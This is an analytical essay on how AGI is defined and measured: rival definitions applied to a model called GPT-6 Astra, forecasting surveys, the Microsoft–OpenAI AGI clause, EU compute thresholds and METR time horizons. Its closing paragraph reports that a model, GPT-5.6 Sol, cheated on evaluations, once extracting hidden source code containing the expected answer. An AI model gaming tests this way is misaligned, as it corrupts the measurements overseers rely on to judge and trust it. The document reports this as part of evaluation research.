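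Many of the older proposals are harder to apply. AGI Society could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a system can create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the system. The coffee test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, which Astra could attempt only with a robot to control. The robot student test requires a machine to earn a university degree.

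AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. For example, OpenAI's more capable internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra only put it into a form that a computer could check. A company can have several systems that together do a wide range of things without any one of them being general.

Some of the best evidence for Astra's breadth comes from people who used it. Huxiu describes how Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor with early access, got the model to build a web page where visitors can walk through the Library of Alexandria, read the scrolls and compare rival theories of how the library was destroyed. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling, and Mollick found that Astra could keep working on one job for days. Huxiu cautions that nearly all such examples came from people with early access or ties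 to OpenAI. It also reports that Astra could complete 12 hours of work by itself when the required success rate was 50%, but only 70 minutes when it was 80%, and the lower figure would matter more to an employer who can't check every result.

### What the sceptics said

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One good example would confirm his prediction, but it would count against Astra being AGI only if AGI means matching people at everything. A system could fail a few such tasks and still meet the ISO/IEC definition, which requires satisfactory performance on a broad range of tasks.

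Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised OpenAI's definitions of AGI. The definition in the company's charter depends on which work is economically valuable. Johnson objected that wages, laws and institutions determine that value, and asked why it should set the threshold for intelligence. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools. She did not believe Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. Her argument better supports withholding a verdict than answering "no", since without a definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either.

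Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He probably meant the jobs he had given it, rather than everything he can do. If he meant everything, he was conceding a lot, because a machine that could do all of an AI researcher's mental work would meet many definitions of human-level AI.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported on 8 October that independent researchers and benchmark creators thought Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. It also reported that OpenAI had abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. GPT-6.2's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in November could not settle the disagreement, because ARC Prize does not treat the test as proof of AGI.

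### Ten tasks for 2027

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic than Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

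They expected ordinary adults to manage four of the tasks, experts another two, and only the most proficient people the remaining four. Going by the order of their list, the groups are:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
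| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

Unlike vaguer claims, Marcus and Brundage's bet has a deadline, a pass mark and a panel of judges. They allow developers to adapt a system to a task, but only with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They excluded physical tasks so that the outcome wouldn't depend on robotics.

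The pass mark of eight tasks is very high, though, because a system that succeeds at all six of the easier tasks still needs two from the hardest group. Hardly anyone has both written a Pulitzer-calibre book and made a Nobel-calibre discovery, so almost every person would fail. Passing would be strong evidence that a system has general ability, but failing would be only weak evidence that it is less general than a person.

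*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Astra's results are relevant to at least two of them. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn many video games, although ARC's games are much smaller than most commercial ones. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is evidence for the last task, but a suggested amendment to the bet would require success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges could also count the discovery of the proof, even though another model made it, because the bet excludes only the use of ten completely separate systems. They would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, and they have wide discretion.

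### Four definitions, one model

J. E. Aguilera Briones tried to explain such disagreements in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which sorts definitions of AGI into families according to what they count as an achievement. The framework rates a leading example of each family as high, partial or low on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
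- whether the definition requires breadth
- whether it says if the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
- whether its meaning stays the same over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies success and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones doesn't turn this into a score, because a company with a stake in the verdict may still write a good definition.

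The framework is then applied to a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only performance-based definitions could support this claim, and only for someone who considered the chosen tasks broad enough. The systems were not AGI under definitions based on psychological tests or on learning. Levels of AGI rated them "Emerging", and the economic definition gave no clear answer without evidence that machines could replace most workers. The claim sounded stronger than it was because it included the psychological definition's comparison with a well-educated adult but not the requirement to match that adult on every ability.

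Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, scored them and applied them to the claim, and says that independent scorers still need to test the framework. The low scores for the performance family also call for some caution, because its example is a composite that Aguilera Briones constructed, with no fixed tasks and no specified group of people. A performance-based definition that fixed both in advance would score better.

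The evidence in that exercise predates Astra. Applying the same four kinds of definition to Astra gives these results:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Untested | The agent benchmarks cover only a small part of paid work |
| Performance-based | Outperform people at many cognitive tasks | Met | 97.6% on research-level mathematics; fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels |
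| Psychometric | Match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities in the AGI Score | Untested | No official score |
| Learning-based | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Untested | Near-perfect on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness, but only in small games |

Astra meets the definition only if the person making the claim can choose the tasks. *Levels of AGI* also measures performance, but without an agreed list of tasks, nobody can say whether Astra reaches the paper's Competent level.

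Astra probably doesn't meet the psychometric definition, because one serious weakness is enough to fail it and Astra still seems weak at long-term memory storage. Brockman would probably be more lenient. He told Stratechery that whether a system stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard some uses of a scratchpad as a way of hiding the weakness.

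OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, so its lack of evidence here is the most surprising. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. A fair test would also require deciding whether "most economically valuable work" includes nursing, building and other physical jobs. If it does, software without a body starts with a large disadvantage.

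Financial markets offer indirect evidence about the economic effects. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect explosive growth from AI to show up in real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies have more reason to borrow and invest, so rates should rise. According to the headline, the market didn't care about Huang's announcement. This is some evidence that investors did not expect explosive growth, but a system could be capable of doing most jobs for years before employers reorganised their work around it.

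### Earlier announcements

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in 2023, well before Astra, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the point when machines acquired language. He suggests to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities.

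Musser points out that human brains don't work this way. Some people lose language after brain damage but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak. His argument explains well why language models are broad, but it doesn't establish how well they must perform to count as AGI. He sets that standard low, since he regards even barely articulate models as general.

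In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in Nature that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind. No person is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

That is a strong reply to Walsh's eight-year-old example, because adults also fail at things that some children can do, but it is weaker against critics who care about learning. Someone who can't drive can usually learn within months and will still know how a year later, whereas a language model's weights normally don't change after training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the entire internet. He would expect it to be more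 compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better. Astra is clearly not AGI by that standard, and a higher score on FrontierMath would not change that. But the standard is far above human level, so a machine with human-level ability would not meet it either.

### Is the concept incoherent, or only vague?

One explanation for the disagreement is that AGI is an incoherent concept. Altman has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, and Johnson's objections also suggest this. Aguilera Briones takes a more moderate view and compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms, mostly from politics, art and morality, that people use both to describe and to praise, so evidence alone can't settle disputes over them.

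The concept of AGI is easy to apply to some systems, which suggests that it is not incoherent. Hardly anyone would call Deep Blue or a pocket calculator AGI, while a machine that could do every kind of human work, learn new skills faster than any person and remember them would satisfy all four definitions in the table.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, offers another explanation by comparing AGI to the destination of a road trip. When a vague target is far away, people agree that they haven't reached it, and they start to argue only as they get close. A family driving from Madrid to Paris would all agree in Madrid that they aren't in Paris. At the first suburbs, one child might say that they have arrived and another that it doesn't count until they see the Eiffel Tower, even though both know what Paris is.

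Irving's explanation fits the history better. Definitions of AGI differed just as much in 2010, but the systems of the time failed every definition, so nobody needed to choose one to judge them. Claims that AGI had arrived became common only once language models could do a wide range of tasks. His explanation also fits the disagreement within OpenAI. Brockman, Altman and Chen all work there and share its charter, yet one thought the company had reached AGI, one expected it to by the end of the year, and one thought it had a fifth of the way to go.

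The analogy works less well for Agüera y Arcas and Bach, because they mean different things by "AGI". Agüera y Arcas is looking for breadth and Bach for efficient learning, and a system can have a lot of one with little of the other. The difference mattered little while the same progress brought AI closer to both. Now one thinks AGI has been reached and the other doesn't, and better measurements won't settle the disagreement.

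Vague thresholds, different definitions and a lack of testing therefore all contribute to the disagreement. Better tests could remove some of it. In Aguilera Briones's exercise, for example, the answer under the learning-based family was "no" partly because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored only 24%. Astra's results on the later games make that "no" much harder to defend. A survey could help separate the causes by asking each expert for a definition, a threshold and an estimate of Astra's score under that definition. Experts who gave the same definition and threshold but different estimates would be disagreeing about Astra, and a test could show whose estimate was right.

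A system can meet the loosest definition of AGI years before it meets the strictest, and experts are likely to disagree throughout that period. By Agüera y Arcas's standard, the period had begun by 2023. Huxiu argues that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, because a system that had really crossed the line would leave nothing to argue about, but this assumes that everyone uses the same definition. Forecasters now need to specify which definition they mean when they say Astra is not AGI, which was unnecessary when they said in 2010 that AGI did not yet exist.

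## What happens when forecasts, contracts and laws depend on the definition?

### Every task or every job

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers predicted when machines would outperform people at work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the two versions of the question they answered.

Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

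The combined answers gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. These dates are hard to reconcile, because jobs consist of tasks. A surgeon examines patients, plans operations, cuts, and talks to relatives. If machines did every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what part of the surgeon's job would be left. One could object that a job also involves fitting the tasks together, but deciding what to do next is a task too. Full automation should therefore be feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. The respondents put it 69 years later, and earlier surveys had found similar gaps:

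| Survey | Every task | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what causes it. The order of the questions may partly explain it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably be more cautious than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Only the task version asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap.

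The answers varied with the format of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of a set of fixed years, while the other half gave a year for each of a set of fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, around 2057, and the second group's put it 17 years away, around 2040.

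The published dates also depend on how researchers process the answers. Each person supplied only three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three people are certain that a machine will arrive in 2030, 2040 and 2120 respectively. The average of their probabilities passes 50% in 2040, but the average of their dates is 2063.

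Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, says that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the later date, but survey respondents were told to disregard adoption. Elsewhere the report describes high-level machine intelligence as doing "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is the wording of an older survey and a much lower standard. Language models drafted most of the report, and the people who checked it missed these mistakes.

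The 2047 date is therefore useful for planning only alongside the question it answers. Changes in the answers to one question may be more informative than the dates, because the wording stays the same. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions and treat this as a robust signal. Between 2022 and 2023, the survey's date for every task did move 13 years earlier, and its date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. But between 2016 and 2022, the date for every task moved one year earlier while the date for all occupations moved 28 years later, so the two questions gave opposite answers about whether researchers had become more optimistic about AI.

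### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed definition. It reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) from April and May 2026. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by how people performed in 2025. The system must do so on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform", and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

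The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, but both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The survey first asked how likely that was, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. Someone who held the median expert view on both questions would therefore see a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of majority agreement by 2050. That chance would not reach 50% until about 2057, if we spread the probability evenly between 2050 and the experts' 75% point, 2065.

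The superforecasters' date of 2047 matches the researchers' date from 2023, although the superforecasters' target is easier in most respects. It leaves out physical work, lets a system fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets it cost more than a person. The researchers' target, high-level machine intelligence, allows none of these exceptions. A forecaster who expected machines to do every task by 2047 should normally expect them to meet the newer definition sooner, so the two groups disagree even though their dates match. The newer definition also requires that the system be on sale and that most of the panel agree about it, which may explain part of the difference.

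Asking what a panel will think is also different from asking what will happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier question from the same institute, which asked what share of panellists would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030. The institute presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, but a person could expect 30% of the panel to say "rapid" and still be almost sure that progress would be slow. The AGI question avoids this error because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the majority could be wrong about whether a system meets the definition, or slow to notice that it does. A footnote in the institute's own post also defines AGI differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system in the 95th percentile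 of every profession could meet the main definition and fail the one in the footnote.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks about something far more specific. Its question on the first "weakly general" AI requires one system to do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test modelled on the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot competition
- score at least 90% on questions such as what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big"
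- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school-leaving test, using only images of the pages
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The question was still open in 2026, and the forecasters' median date was 3 September 2027. The median was 8 November 2030 for a harder question about "general" AI, which also requires a machine to assemble a complicated model car.

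Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to narrow a vague idea before it can settle a question, and that narrower targets are easier to hit, which probably makes its forecast dates earlier than those of broad surveys. The date for the "weakly general" question may also depend as much on what testers choose to do as on what the machines can do. Language models had gone far beyond school mathematics by 2025, so the remaining uncertainty is probably about whether anyone will test a single system on the less fashionable parts of the list.

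| Forecasters | Target | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Four specific tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
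| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations | 2116 |

Part of the spread comes from who answered and when. Experts can also disagree widely about a precise target. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Unlike a question about "AGI", this one could be settled by a correct proof, so the experts were disagreeing about AI, with little room to disagree about what the question meant.

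Metaculus still needs people to decide doubtful cases. Under the question's text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is sufficient. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choosing decide by majority vote. That arrangement is good enough for a forecasting contest, but OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar with billions of dollars at stake.

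### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion. According to Huxiu, OpenAI insisted on a clause that would immediately end Microsoft's rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that AGI had been achieved. The clause was meant to keep AGI out of the hands of a single company, in line with OpenAI's founding promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

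Under this version, people could check only whether the board had declared AGI. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but Huxiu reports that the contract never made clear what AGI was. A contract can work without a definition if it names someone to decide. Building contracts often let an architect certify that a house is finished. But the architect is supposed to be impartial, and OpenAI stood to gain from its own declaration. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI prematurely, since OpenAI might have used a declaration to end or change Microsoft's rights.

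In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial threshold. AGI would mean systems capable of earning the maximum profits that early investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which totaled about $100 billion. Willison's history of the clause quotes a news report of this, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

Accountants can measure profit, which makes it easier to verify than a board's opinion, but profit depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do. A model that makes $20 billion a year in profit would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years. If a rival starts a price war and halves that profit, the same model needs ten years. A program for ranking web search results might also earn $100 billion, and it would still be narrow AI. The word "capable" weakens the test further, because someone would have to estimate what a system could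 earn before it had earned it.

The third version came in October 2025, when OpenAI converted its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. In their joint announcement, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025), the companies said that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel's verdict would matter less than before, because Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models that came after AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would still last only until AGI. According to Lockwood's summary, its rights to confidential development methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

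The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the missing definition. The announcement didn't specify who would be on the panel or what test they would use, so the result could have depended on who was chosen. In September 2026, a panel of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh would presumably have voted two to one that AGI had arrived, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had said so in 2023. If Joscha Bach had taken Norvig's place, the vote would probably have gone the other way on the same evidence.

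Huxiu reports that in February 2026 the companies jointly confirmed that the definition and the procedure still stood, but two months later they dropped the trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The statement does not mention AGI, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company for its customers, takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI condition is gone.

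It is easy to verify that 2030 or 2032 has arrived, but those dates don't measure anything about AI. The companies have not said that they removed the trigger because AGI was impossible to define, and they had other reasons to renegotiate. For example, the new terms let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Even so, two companies with excellent lawyers and strong incentives to get the definition right tried a board, reportedly a sum of money, and a panel within seven years, and then switched to fixed dates.

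The change also let OpenAI talk about AGI with less contractual risk. If the October terms had still been in force in September 2026, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake. Instead, Greg Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without affecting the contract. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that nobody can judge contractual rights or regulatory triggers that depend on AGI until someone has settled what counts as AGI, a problem OpenAI and Microsoft avoided by removing AGI from the contract.

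### "Significant generality" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law therefore needs a test for which models are general-purpose.

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The Act doesn't mention human-level ability, so a model can qualify while being far from AGI. It also doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, how well the model must do them, or when two tasks are distinct. The same gaps make it hard to place real systems in the *Levels of AGI* grid. According to the Act's preamble, models with at least a billion weights, trained on a large amount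 of data in the way language models are, should count as significantly general.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines that give developers a measurable test for whether a model is "general-purpose". A model presumably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text.

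Developers can estimate the first number using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. A model with N weights trained on D pieces therefore needs about 6 × N × D operations. A model with a billion weights, the size hinted at in the preamble, reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion pieces of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion pieces, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so it would have been over the threshold in 2020.

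The Commission also gives examples of large models that do not count as general-purpose, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. Models for playing chess or video games and models of the weather are excluded because they don't produce any of the listed outputs. A model that transcribes speech meets both conditions, since it exceeds the threshold and generates text, but the Commission still excludes it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The two conditions are only an indication, and the Act's wording prevails in exceptional cases. A model below the threshold can therefore also count, if it is significantly general.

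The main advantage of a legal test based on training compute is that a company can work out its likely legal position before training starts, because it knows how large a model it plans to build and how much data it will use. It doesn't need to choose a list of human abilities, a sample of adults or a harness. A different harness can greatly change a model's test score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, but it can't change the amount of computing used to train the model. Two officials with the same records should get almost the same answer.

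Neither of the Commission's two conditions measures the range of tasks a model can do. An image generator trained with enough computing would presumably count as general-purpose in the EU, while *Levels of AGI* lists DALL-E 2, which also makes images from text, as narrow. AlphaFold 3 falls outside the Commission's conditions because it produces molecular structures, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose. In both cases the EU classification depends on the type of output, which is a crude measure of how many tasks a model can do.

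The amount of computing used in training is also a crude guide to what a model can do. Training a model with 3 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²² operations, a quarter of the threshold. With better data and methods than OpenAI had in 2020, that model could be more useful than GPT-3, and for more tasks, even though GPT-3 is above the threshold. Sarma and colleagues accept that computing thresholds in general are comparatively easy to administer. But they warn that the same amount of computing can produce different abilities, that developers may deliberately stay just below a threshold, and that outsiders often can't verify the figures.

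The exceptions can correct some of these errors, but applying them requires the judgement that the threshold was supposed to replace. The developer of the small model would have to decide whether it displays significant generality, with no guidance beyond the Act's. The threshold is most reliable for models whose status nobody would dispute, such as the largest language models, which exceed it hundreds of times over and plainly do many things.

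This may be a reasonable trade-off for a legal filter. A wrongly included developer has to produce some documents, and the law can reserve its stricter duties for other models. The Act does this with a second presumption, at 10²⁵ operations, for models that may pose "systemic risk", whereas the leading companies' own safety policies refer to particular dangerous abilities. But a fixed threshold of 10²³ operations covers different kinds of models over time. As training methods improve, a model of GPT-3's ability needs less computing and may fall below the threshold, while cheaper chips let more specialised models, such as those that forecast weather, exceed it. The Commission can revise the threshold to keep up, but counts of general-purpose models made before and after the revision would not be comparable.

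## Can progress be measured without a line between narrow and general?

OpenAI and Microsoft dealt with the problem of defining AGI by taking it out of their contract. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the whole field should similarly take AGI out of its goals.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. The trap that matters most for measurement is "generality debt", which builds up when researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding which tasks matter, who should benefit and how to test the result. It is similar to "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later.

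If a laboratory can improve its model at either reading X-rays or writing Swahili, but not both, the goal of generality doesn't help it choose, because either would make the model more general. The laboratory has to decide whether patients or Swahili speakers need the help more, but it can avoid giving a reason for its choice by saying that it is working toward AGI.

The word "generality" also has too many meanings. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system performs, the variety of data it handles and its success on tasks it was not trained on. They note that most papers whose argument depends on generality never define it. They recommend many specific goals instead of a single general one.

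In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy, because companies need years to find uses for a new technology and reorganise their work around it. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. If they are right, the arrival of AGI is the wrong signal for governments to wait for before acting.

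One reply is that a distant goal can be useful even if nobody can say exactly when they have reached it. "Curing cancer" attracts money and talented people, while doctors measure their progress by survival rates for particular tumours. Vague goals can also help people warn of dangers early. Gubrud warned in 1997 about factories and armies run by machines with general ability, decades before anyone could have written a benchmark for such machines. Someone working from a list of specific research goals that year would probably have missed the danger.

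Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the related reply that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They concede they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. But they think people usually want AGI as a goal because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also expect the word to keep attracting hype however carefully researchers define it. Their case is stronger against AGI as a measure of progress than against AGI as a subject for research or warnings, since people can warn about AGI without a unit for measuring it.

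### The length of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

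P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". The 80% horizon is the task length at which (t/h)^β equals 1/4.

Huxiu reported two figures for GPT-6 Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, which together determine the whole curve. The first is about ten times the second, so β is about 0.6.

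| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that Astra succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

If the figures are time horizons, the 12 hours is how long the tasks take humans, not how long Astra works alone. Models typically finish several times faster on tasks they complete. The 50% is a success rate across tasks, so it doesn't mean that Astra has an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

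Huxiu does not name the evaluator behind the Astra figures, and METR's list of measurements does not confirm them. As updated in May 2026, four months before Astra's release, the list ended with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

There is good reason to doubt that Astra's 12-hour figure came from the same tasks. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026. If Astra's horizon were also 12 hours, there would have been no progress in seven months. Horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, and at that pace 12 hours should have grown to about 40, roughly a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the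 claim that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about that long. The 12-hour and 70-minute figures are therefore unconfirmed and may come from a different set of tasks.

The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. In March, METR (2026) explained that its logistic fit tends to be too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For the models of the time, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Corrections that large would lower Astra's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.8 hours and raise its 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 140 minutes.

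The trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds could multiply or divide a horizon by 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to its best contractors, a possible bias that remains untested.

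Making a task ten times longer for humans doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

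### Which tasks have a length?

A model's time horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose, even though human completion time seems to give almost any task the common unit that generality lacks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs became 2.4 and 3.6 times as large, although the models had not changed. The old margins of error were wide enough to include most of the new estimates.

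METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model could have a horizon of a day in programming and a few minutes in another field. An overall horizon would need a weight for each field, as other averages do.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness.

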